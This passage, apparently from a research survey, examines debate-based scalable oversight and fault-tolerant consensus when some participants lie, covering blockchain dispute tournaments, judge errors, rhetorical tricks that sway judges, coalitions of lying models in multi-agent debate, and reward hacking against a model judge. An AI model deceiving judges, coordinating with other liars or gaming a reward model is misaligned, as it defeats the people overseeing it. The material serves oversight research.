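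On a blockchain, deadlines can make the knockout the slower of the two. Designers assume that an attacker can block other people's messages for up to a week in total. The judge can't tell a liar who is stalling from an honest entrant whose messages are blocked, so it has to wait a week before eliminating anyone for silence. According to *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a post by the designers of PRT's successor, each round of PRT lasts about a week and two hours if the false entrants stall in every round. Ten rounds would then take about ten weeks.

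That successor, *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024), is a knockout tournament with second chances, designed to reduce the delay. A claim gets only eight spare hours in each match. If it runs out of time, it loses the match but stays in the tournament, and the judge eliminates it after 21 losses. An attacker who can block messages for only a week can't make an honest claim lose that many matches. Each round matches claims with similar numbers of losses. Otherwise, the attacker could deliberately lose with half of its claims in every round to keep the other half free of losses.

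| False entrants | Longest delay in PRT | Longest delay in Dave |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28 days | 22 days |
| 256 | 57 days | 27 days |
| 4,096 | 85 days | 30 days |
| About 1 million | 142 days | 35 days |
| About 4 billion | 227 days | 43 days |

The PRT figures apply the post's formula to the single-stage version. With several stages, the delay grows faster because the attacker can also fill the smaller tournaments. Dave's figures assume that the attacker stalls but doesn't block anyone's messages. If the attacker also blocks messages for its full week, a million false entrants can cause a delay of 50 days. The logarithmic growth has been proved, but the exact delays come from a stalling strategy that was the best in every case small enough to search completely by computer.

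BoLD, which Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues designed at the company Offchain Labs (*BoLD*, 2024), is closer to a round-robin tournament. The honest side defends the correct claim and attacks all the false ones at the same time. Nehab and colleagues, who work on the rival system, estimated what an honest participant would need against an attacker who spends three million ether, Ethereum's currency.

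| Protocol | Deposit (ether) | Expenses (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRT, one stage | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| BoLD, three stages | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

The honest participant gets the money back afterwards but needs it during the dispute. In BoLD, an attacker could therefore win by outspending the honest side. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) tries to keep the all-play-all affordable by spreading it over several rounds. The honest participant typically doubles its number of matches each round and uses its winnings to pay the next round's deposits. If it starts with one match, it can deal with 1,023 challengers in ten rounds.

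BoLD went live on the rollups Arbitrum One and Arbitrum Nova on 12 February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker could steal about $10 billion in assets from Arbitrum by getting a false claim accepted. PRT started more cautiously. Its developer, Cartesi, launched it on Ethereum in June 2025 with a $1,000 bounty for anyone who could break it (*Goodbye 2025*, 2025). A new version followed in November. *Cartesi PRT Honeypot v2*, a page on the rollup-monitoring site L2BEAT, lists the entry deposit as 0.232 ether and warns that attackers could steal the funds if no honest and able participant checks the results. The software can also have bugs, even though the theorem holds for the protocol. According to Cartesi's *Ecosystem Updates July 2026* (2026), the developers are adding a waiting period in which independent observers can verify a tournament's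 outcome before it becomes final.

### Small errors over many matches

Unlike a judge that checks a step of a computation, a judge of arguments makes mistakes, and a tournament gives it many chances to make them. Suppose the judge wrongly decides against the honest entrant in 1% of matches, independently each time. The honest entrant then survives a ten-match knockout 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). In a round-robin with 1,023 false entrants, it stays unbeaten in about one tournament in 29,000.

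A round-robin tournament can still choose a liar if the entrant with the most wins is declared the winner. The honest entrant can expect about 1,013 wins, but the other liars can all lose on purpose to one liar, who then has at least 1,022.

Repeating each match and taking the majority verdict helps. The table is for a worse judge, who decides against the honest entrant in 10% of debates.

| Debates per match | Chance of losing a match | Chance of surviving the knockout | Chance of staying unbeaten in the all-play-all |
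|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | Practically zero |
| 5 | 0.86% | 92% | 0.015% |
| 9 | 0.089% | 99.1% | 40% |
| 19 | 0.0004% | 99.996% | 99.6% |

To reach at least 99% reliability, the honest entrant must take part in 90 debates in the knockout and 19,437 in the all-play-all. The number of repetitions needed per match grows only logarithmically with the number of matches, so even a very large tournament can be reliable if the judge's errors are independent.

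Repeating a debate may well not correct the judges' errors. If a judge falls for the same argument every time, repetition changes nothing. If an argument fools 60% of judges, repetition makes matters worse, because the debater who uses it wins a single debate 60% of the time but a majority of nine debates 73% of the time.

A coalition can also choose whom the honest entrant meets. In PRT this is harmless, since every false claim fails the same kind of check. In a judged knockout, the liars can deliberately lose to their most persuasive member so that it reaches the honest entrant. Suppose that member wins 30% of its matches against the honest entrant and the others win 1%. Over ten rounds, the honest entrant's chance of winning the tournament is then 64% (0.99⁹ × 0.7), compared with 90% if every liar won only 1%. A designer therefore has to base the number of repetitions on the most persuasive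 liar's win rate rather than the average.

### Choosing the better of two models

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) applies the assumption of one honest prover to machine learning. In its motivating example, a researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact and wants to know which is more accurate. Checking a prediction requires making and imaging the proteins, so the researcher can check very few. Two provers who know more about the models and the true answers offer to help, and one of them is honest.

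When the two models make the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so the researcher only needs to compare them on inputs where they differ. The researcher draws a random sample of those inputs and asks both provers for the correct answers. If the provers disagree about an answer, the researcher does one experiment to find out who is right and relies on that prover for the rest, so a larger sample doesn't require more experiments. The researcher then chooses the model that made fewer mistakes on the sample.

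Drawing the sample is difficult. If the models differ on one input in a billion, the researcher won't find such inputs by chance, and a dishonest prover could supply inputs that favour its preferred model. *Refereed Learning* therefore includes a procedure that guarantees a correctly distributed sample. If the provers disagree about how many such inputs lie in a given range, they can settle the dispute by repeatedly halving the range, as in the prime-counting debate, until they are disputing a single input.

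In the basic case, where all inputs count equally and a prediction is either right or wrong, with high probability the chosen model makes at most 1 + ε times as many errors as the better one. If ε is 0.1 and the better model is wrong on 1,000 inputs, the chosen model is wrong on at most 1,100. The sample size is proportional to 1 + 1/ε², which is 101 for ε = 0.1 and 10,001 for ε = 0.01. For other ways of measuring error and other distributions of inputs, the factor rises to 3 + ε. With a single untrusted prover, the researcher would have to check almost every input to get a comparable guarantee.

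This can require a lot of computation from the provers. An input of d bits can take 2ᵈ values, about a billion when d is 30, and provers who start with no knowledge of the models may have to query them an exponential number of times. Canetti and his co-authors prove that this is unavoidable if the models are black boxes. If the provers can read the models' code, a protocol that worked for every pair of models would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, so it can't run in polynomial time unless 3SAT can be solved in polynomial time. Provers can save work if they know something about the models' structure, for instance that each model depends on only a few bits of the input.

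The theorems are for two provers, but the idea seems to extend to more. The researcher can check one disputed answer at a time by experiment and dismiss every prover who got it wrong. Each experiment exposes at least one liar, so with five provers, one of them honest, the researcher would need at most four experiments.

### What carries over to AI debate

A liar can join the honest side and then concede the decisive point. The computation hash suggests a remedy, which is to have debaters commit to a complete written argument at the start, as doubly-efficient debate already requires. Any supporter can then defend that argument, and the judge can ignore a concession that contradicts it.

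Teams are harder to form in AI debate, however. An exact computation has only one correct record, so all honest entrants post the same hash and end up on the same team. Two honest language models would probably write different arguments for the same answer, so they would enter the tournament separately and might meet in a match in which neither had made a mistake. The judge would need a rule for such matches, such as letting both arguments through, and dishonest debaters could try to exploit that rule.

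The search for the first disputed step runs into a similar problem. Suppose step 40 of an argument is to judge whether a study has a clear flaw. Two honest debaters ask different panels of people, and one gets "yes" while the other gets "no". Everything after step 40 may then differ, and the search leads to a step that both carried out properly. The debaters could avoid this by using one shared record of people's answers, or by stating probabilities and allowing for small differences, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do. In either case, a single check no longer proves that somebody lied. If people are right 90% of the time, a researcher who used human judgement as the ground truth in refereed learning would dismiss the honest prover after one dispute in ten. Asking more people would reduce this risk if their errors are independent.

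An honest entrant in PRT can also find any false step by rerunning the program, so the method has no equivalent of an obfuscated argument. A tournament doesn't help with obfuscated arguments in debate, and the coalition could send its most confusing one through to the final.

Jiang and colleagues prove, in a model of debate, that judges less capable than the debaters cannot reliably settle complex adversarial disputes. Their collaborative method and refereed delegation both narrow a dispute to a single point that the judge can verify, but refereed delegation doesn't need dishonest servers to cooperate, because a server that refuses to answer loses.

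Nehab and colleagues define "one honest player" as a quantity of resources rather than a person, because an honest participant who runs out of money or computing power can no longer defend the correct claim. An honest debater likewise needs enough words and computing time for every match. Against 1,023 liars, with nine debates per match, it needs enough for 90 debates in a knockout tournament and 9,207 if every debater faces every other.

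## Experiments in which a judge decides

Repeating matches helps an honest debater only if it wins more than half its matches against a liar. Experiments can measure whether it does, but nearly all of those with an outside judge use two debaters, so they don't test whether an honest debater would keep any advantage against a coalition of liars.

Recent work builds on two studies from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about a text that only the debaters could read. In that setting, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that judges who could see everything the debaters saw did not consistently do better with debate than when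 they answered alone.

Khan and colleagues attributed most wrong verdicts in debate to the debater arguing for the right answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations. When a single honest debater faces several dishonest ones, no teammate can make up for such a mistake.

### When a critic helps

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge saw the whole problem and had to decide whether a stronger model's solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles. The table shows how much a critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

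| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

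A wider gap in general ability did not guarantee a bigger gain. The last pair had a wider gap than the third, but the critic made no difference. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

In the other two pairs, judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken. They treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself instead of as a claim to verify. Such a judge might well treat four critics as four separate pieces of evidence, but the merging argument holds only if the verdict does not depend on the number of speakers.

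Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, since almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. An honest debater with few words might therefore still be effective. But these critics were free to agree with the solution, and nobody had told them to lie. A coalition of dishonest debaters could make false criticisms that the honest debater would have to answer.

### How debaters mislead judges

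Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks can sway people. Language models wrote 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four tricks: an early framing that anchors the judge, logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

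The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, though the effect of any one trick was too uncertain to establish. Only 30% of participants could say which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other participants chose it 63% of the time. The researchers had kept only versions that swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a weaker effect. The tricks also worked for the side with the right answer, so they favour liars only if honest debaters are less willing to use them.

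Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the order never changed within a story. The accuser spoke first in two stories and second in two others, which may have been harder. If the effect is real, it would matter more in larger debates, since an honest debater among five would speak first only one time in five under a random order.

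In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied debates about whether a language model's answer contained a mistake. Debaters who had to win misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, such as calling something "fundamentally flawed". Chen and colleagues compared this competitive format with a collaborative one, in which they told debaters to supply missing evidence, check their own claims and accept the other side's correct points.

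Each format was scored on how well it detected mistakes, with more weight on catching them than on avoiding false alarms. In four of six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the pair's better model working alone. Collaborative debate was the only format that beat the better model on average.

Chen and colleagues also prove that competition alone does not guarantee any improvement. Each debater's payoff depends on the verdict, not on the truth, so there is always an equilibrium in which the debaters' statements are unrelated to the right answer and the judge learns nothing from them.

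The proof treats the debate as cheap talk, meaning that debaters can make false statements as easily as true ones. It leaves out the judge's ability to check claims. The prime-counting debate works because the judge can divide 15 by three and see that Alice is wrong. The proof also compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate. Because it defines collaborative debaters as wanting to inform the judge, its result doesn't cover a coalition that only pretends to collaborate.

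### Debaters under pressure to win

Most of these experiments instruct a model to argue for an answer rather than train it to, and training could produce more skilful liars. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a model trained to please a language-model judge learns to fool it into giving high rewards, and that adding an opponent reduces this. Their finding supports the basic idea of debate under more realistic conditions, but it depends on the opponent having a reason to object.

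An opponent may help mainly by making the judge harder to exploit, rather than in the way the theory suggests, by leading the judge to the decisive point. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* extends the 2018 image experiment by varying how hard the programs search for persuasive evidence. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the search grew stronger, while debate stayed about the same. But debate barely beat a simpler method that combined the same judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. When the judges were also trained, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

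### Human and model judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the technology in general.

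Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterward. About 21% switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Model judges often failed to correct themselves. When a prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate. With the same kind of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Some of these differences may reflect how the models interpreted their instructions, since the prompt told them to keep to a viewpoint but also to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough.

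The human result shows that honesty can have an advantage, but at 57.6% the advantage is narrow. Even if every verdict were independent, a match would need more than 200 repetitions for the majority to be right 99% of the time. It is also unclear how far positive results will carry over to stronger systems. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier oversight experiments and finds that human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not.

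### Several judges

Carro and colleagues also tried juries. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and used their individual verdicts to work out how each group would have voted. Many of these people had then discussed the debate and given a final verdict, and panels of language models did the same.

| Jury | How it decided | Accuracy before debate | Final accuracy |
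|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Three people | Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Two to four people | Discussion, then separate verdicts | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of one model | Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Seven copies of one model | Discussion, then separate verdicts | 50.5% | 48.1% |
| Seven models of different kinds | Discussion, then separate verdicts | 61.3% | 64.3% |

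Voting produced the largest gains among people, but the arithmetic of majority voting may explain much of this. Individual voters in the experiment gained about 13 points on average. If three independent voters each improve by that much, from 45% to 58%, their majority improves from about 43% to 62%, almost exactly what the groups achieved.

Discussion added nothing to what people had already gained from the debate. When the judges were copies of one model, discussion made them conform. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree raised the minority's rate to 54%. Judges who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while judges who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time.

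In mixed panels of seven judges, discussion instead raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. However, the judges differed in both their underlying model and the personality the prompt assigned, so it is unclear which difference helped. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven brought no reliable improvement.

### When a jury's errors fail to cancel

According to UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, both UK AISI and Anthropic have identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the danger. But if most jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves the error, and adding jurors with the same bias doesn't help.

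Voudouris and colleagues also stress the worst claim that a debater can steer the debate towards, whereas experiments with assigned claims measure average accuracy. An invented example shows why this matters for a coalition of liars. Suppose a judge is wrong about one claim in 100, and the liars know which ones. A liar who can steer the debate to any of 50 claims has a 39% chance of finding one that the judge gets wrong. Four liars with 50 different claims each have an 87% chance between them. A jury of three would cut that chance to about 6% if its members err independently, but would leave it at 87% if they all make the same errors.

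Real juries fall somewhere in between. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a jury's error, where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's chance of being wrong and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors:

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K

K judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is zero, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of judges, and if ρ is one, extra judges make no difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.24 between different language models, and 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used for training. The table applies the formula to these figures.

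| Judges | Worth if errors are independent | Worth with different models (ρ = 0.24) | Worth with versions of one model (ρ = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

When models judged ordinary answers, without a debate, juries were only slightly more accurate than single judges. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% for juries of one, three and five copies of a small model. It also finds that mixing model families does not by itself make the errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* examined 319 cases in which the majority was wrong. In 150 of them, removing one group of judges with similar errors would have made the majority right, but the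 researchers already knew the correct answers.

Changing how verdicts are combined can help if only some judges are unreliable. *RoPoLL* proves that a single corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average of scores by any amount, and gives a method that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury. The method would not protect a jury from an argument that fools most of its members, which is what a coalition of dishonest debaters would look for.

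### An experiment with a coalition

There is very little direct evidence about larger debates. One replication added debaters to a judged debate, but it used only 15 questions and a single run. If a judge answers nine of 15 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy runs from about 36% to 80%, so even a large effect of the extra debaters could easily go undetected.

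A more informative experiment would hold the total speaking time fixed while varying the number of liars and whether they coordinate. It could work as follows:

1. The experimenters choose yes-or-no questions that the judge cannot answer reliably alone. They confirm that an honest debater usually beats one liar.
2. One honest debater faces one, two, four or eight liars, who all defend the wrong answer. Every debate has 1,000 words in total, 500 for each side.
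3. With coordination off, each liar sees only the public transcript. With coordination on, the liars agree on a plan beforehand and can exchange private messages during the debate.
4. The experimenters repeat the debates with several liars but give every debater an equal share of the 1,000 words.

The experimenters would need to train the liars in each condition, because a model that is only told to lie may make little use of a private channel. They would also need to test a lone liar with as much computing time as a coalition has in total. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a coalition won because it had more debaters or because it used more computing time.

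| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| One liar with extra computing time against four coordinated liars, 500 words per side | Whether the number of voices sways the judge |
| Four separate liars against four coordinated liars, 500 words per side | The benefit of coordination |
| Four coordinated liars with 500 words between them against four with 200 words each | The cost to the honest debater of having fewer words |

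If the judge ignores how many debaters are on each side, the merging argument limits what a coalition can achieve when each side has 500 words. If four coordinated liars did much better than one liar with the same computing time, the number of debaters would probably be influencing the judge. The argument sets no such limit when the honest debater has only 200 words.

Each condition would need about 330 debates to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the judge's accuracy from 75% to 65%. Steps 2 to 4 include 13 conditions, or about 4,300 debates, and testing the lone liar with extra computing time would take another 330 for each coalition size it has to match. This is practical with model judges, since Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from them. But people and models responded differently to debate in their experiments, so human judges would need a separate test.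 If each person judged one debate, as in the studies by Carro and Liu, a single comparison would take about 660 people. The comparison between four separate liars and four coordinated ones would be a good place to start, because no existing experiment with a judge measures the added effect of coordination.

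## Experiments in which the debaters themselves agree on an answer

A consensus debate has no outside judge, so liars try to persuade the other debaters. Several of these experiments include more than one liar, which experiments with a judge almost never do.

### Members who are also voters

In a consensus debate, the members first answer the question separately. They then read one another's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds, and usually vote at the end. Each member therefore both argues for an answer and helps decide the outcome. A member is not rewarded for refuting a liar, and the liar keeps its vote even when its argument has been refuted.

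Each time a liar converts an honest debater, the gap between the right and wrong answers shifts by two votes, because one answer loses a vote and the other gains it. Suppose ten debaters vote and all the honest ones start with the right answer. A single liar starts behind by nine votes to one but wins after converting five debaters. Three liars together need to convert only three.

Discussion may not help much even when every debater is honest. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Choi and colleagues argued in 2025 that when similar models exchange information on equal terms, their expected belief in the right answer does not improve. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that extra rounds brought little benefit, but increasing the number of debaters from two to as many as six generally raised accuracy.

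### One adversary among three

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured how a single adversary affects the honest members' answers. Three models answered a question and then revised their answers four times. At most one of the three was an adversary, whose prompt gave it a wrong answer to defend with brief, plausible reasoning. The questions were 262 hard mathematics problems, 682 science problems and 1,319 school arithmetic problems. The researchers ran each debate three times and counted how often the honest members were right, without taking a vote.

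The researchers began with three copies of one model, then replaced one copy with a different model, which was honest in some debates and adversarial in others. The replacement was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in mathematics and Google's Gemma 2B in arithmetic. The table shows the accuracy of the honest copies, excluding the replacement.

| Main model and task | Before discussion | Final, three honest copies | Final, honest newcomer | Final, adversarial newcomer |
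|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 44% | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 76% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 42% | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Three honest copies gained nothing from talking to one another. The adversary cut Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by half but had almost no effect on GPT-4.1's.

The Llama copies lost accuracy because they changed their answers more often. After reading one another's first answers, three honest copies changed 12% of their answers, and 89% of those changes were to wrong answers. With an adversarial newcomer, the copies changed 44% of their answers, and 90% of those changes were to wrong answers. These harmful changes therefore rose from 11% of all answers to 40%. With an honest newcomer, the copies changed about as many answers, but only 35% of the changes were to wrong answers.

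An unchanged average can also hide an adversary's influence. When the adversary was itself a copy of GPT-4.1, the honest copies finished with as many right answers as they did without it, because they lost 78 right answers and gained 78 others. In some debates the adversary kept them on a wrong answer, while in others its presence stopped them from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

### What mixing models gains and costs

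A designer who adds a different model may not know whether it is honest. Adding it pays on average if the chance that it is adversarial is below

gain from an honest newcomer / (gain from an honest newcomer + loss from an adversarial one).

Nilayam and colleagues calculated this threshold from the share of answer changes that ended in a wrong answer. That measure ignores the rise in the number of changes, so it makes the adversary's effect on Llama-3.1-70B look almost harmless. Thresholds calculated from final accuracy are quite different.

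| Main model | Gain in final accuracy (points) | Loss in final accuracy (points) | Threshold from final accuracy | Threshold from harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.3 | 20.0 | 59% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 0.3 | 96% | 88% |
| Llama 1B | 3.6 | 6.9 | 34% | 77% |

By final accuracy, the smallest model should not accept a newcomer that has even a 40% chance of being adversarial.

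Mixing models may also protect a group that already contains a liar. Nilayam and colleagues started with two honest copies and one adversarial copy of the same model, then replaced one honest copy with an honest gpt-oss-120b. They counted how often at least one honest member ended up wrong on problems that both had initially answered correctly. If even one honest member switches to a wrong answer, the right answer no longer has a majority.

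| Main model and task | Two honest copies | One honest copy and one honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Part of this improvement is automatic, because the mixed group has only one copy left to mislead. If at least one of two Llama copies went wrong on 30.8% of the problems, the average copy went wrong on at least 15.4%. The fall to 6.1% suggests that the new model also helped the remaining copy. For GPT-4.1 in mathematics, half of 9.1% is about 4.6%, so having one fewer copy to mislead could explain the whole fall to 5.4%.

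The experiment also can't separate the effects of diversity and ability. The newcomer was probably much better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-70B, and a stronger version of the same model might have helped as much. Adding a different model of equal ability would be a cleaner test of diversity.

These adversaries followed a fixed prompt, and more skilful persuasion can do far more damage. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one dishonest insider lowered the honest members' accuracy from about 69% to 25%, and that training the honest members against such persuasion restored almost all of the lost accuracy. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) describes a related method that uses reinforcement learning to teach models to recognise which of their peers are reliable.

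### Why fewer than a third must be faulty

Computer scientists faced the problem of unreliable group members long before language models. Its best-known form comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commander orders several lieutenants to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants can also send messages to one another. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who says different things to different people. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. This is possible only if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors.

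Three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander orders a loyal lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat. Either the commander or the other lieutenant is lying, and the loyal lieutenant cannot tell which.

If one of four generals is a traitor, the loyal ones can still agree on an order. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three orders he has heard.

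- *One lieutenant is the traitor.* The loyal commander orders an attack. Each loyal lieutenant has the commander's order and a truthful report from the other loyal lieutenant, so "attack" wins by at least two to one.
- *The commander is the traitor.* The commander tells two lieutenants to attack and one to retreat. All three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so each has two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and they all attack.

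The limit of one third comes from the traitors' ability to tell different people different things. Lamport and colleagues show that if messages carry signatures nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. A public transcript has a similar effect in a debate, since everyone sees the same statements and can count the same votes. But even when everyone agrees on the count, the winning answer is right only if the right votes outnumber the wrong ones.

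Fault-tolerant voting also treats honest participants' votes as independent of the traitors' arguments. A loyal general reports what it has seen of the enemy, which traitors can't change, and then follows the procedure exactly. In a consensus debate, members vote after reading the liars' arguments. An honest member who believes those arguments casts the same wrong vote as a liar, so there can be more wrong votes than liars.

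In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. None, one or three of the copies kept asserting the same false answer. Three is the most liars that the classical limit allows in a group of ten. After each round, the researchers privately asked each honest copy for its answer. The experiment covered six models and 143 questions.

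| Liars among ten | Honest members who end with the false answer | Average votes for the false answer if all ten voted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 44.8% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 60.5% | 7.2 |

Huang and colleagues held no vote, so the last column is the number of liars plus the number of honest members they converted. If the liars had persuaded no one, the false answer would have received about one vote in a group with one liar and about three in a group with three.

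An honest member with bad information can have a similar effect. In one comparison in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of three answered about 88% of ethics questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 72% when one member had received a false fact and to 55% when all three had.

### Can language models follow a voting procedure?

The classical theorems guarantee that a suitable procedure exists, but language models may not follow it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of models to settle on any number that one of them had started with. No number was better than another, so the models had no reason to hold out. Even without adversaries, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its prompt did not mention adversaries, and in 59.1% when the prompt mentioned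 that there might be some. Adding one to four adversaries to eight honest members made agreement even rarer. Most of these groups ran out of time, and few settled on an invalid number.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave 15 honest models a similar task and found that they often failed to agree, even with far fewer adversaries than the classical limit allows. In one set of experiments, with ten runs per condition, the honest members agreed in seven runs with no adversary, one run with two adversaries and three runs with four. The researchers then added a classical filter in which each honest member discards the B highest and B lowest numbers before making its next proposal, where B is the number of adversaries. With the filter, the group agreed in all ten runs with two adversaries and all ten with four.

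These adversaries pushed towards very high or very low numbers, which the filter is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary who proposed numbers within the honest range could get past it. The filter also works only on answers that can be put in order. If a group is deciding whether a painter was born in Amsterdam or Orchies, there is no highest or lowest answer to discard. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) describes a method for ordinary text, in which each member scores its peers' answers and ignores the lowest-scoring ones. This method depends on members recognising bad answers, which a persuasive liar tries to prevent.

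### Several liars, with and without a shared answer

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the experiment closest to a test of coordination. Five copies of GPT-4o answered questions, and usually one to three of them were dishonest. In one condition the liars all promoted the same wrong answer, and in another each liar chose its own. After one round of revision, a separate model read all five responses and chose the group's final answer. The group answered some questions correctly without liars, and the table shows how many of those it got wrong with liars.

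| Liars among five | Shared wrong answer | Separately chosen wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

With three liars, a shared answer did 17 points more damage, but coordination may account for only part of that. The first row shows a gap of seven points even with a single liar, who has nobody to coordinate with, so chance or differences in the prompts must have produced that gap. The researchers also caution that the conditions differed in more than coordination. The sample is small too, since the percentages fit a total of about 53 questions, which makes 17 points nine questions.

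Liars who were supposed to choose their answers independently also converged, since they read one another's answers. Asked which film had earned the most worldwide, three such liars all ended on *Titanic*. The two honest members kept to the right answer, *Avatar*, and the deciding model agreed with them because their evidence was better. When the liars instead promoted *Avengers: Endgame* together from the start, both honest members became unsure, and the deciding model followed the majority.

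Three liars with a shared answer would have won every simple vote, because they were a majority of the five participants, but the deciding model rejected their answer on more than 70% of the questions. Stronger models did better. The three liars changed 6.9% of the right answers into wrong ones when every participant and the deciding model ran on GPT-5, and 3.3% when they all ran on GPT-6 Astra.

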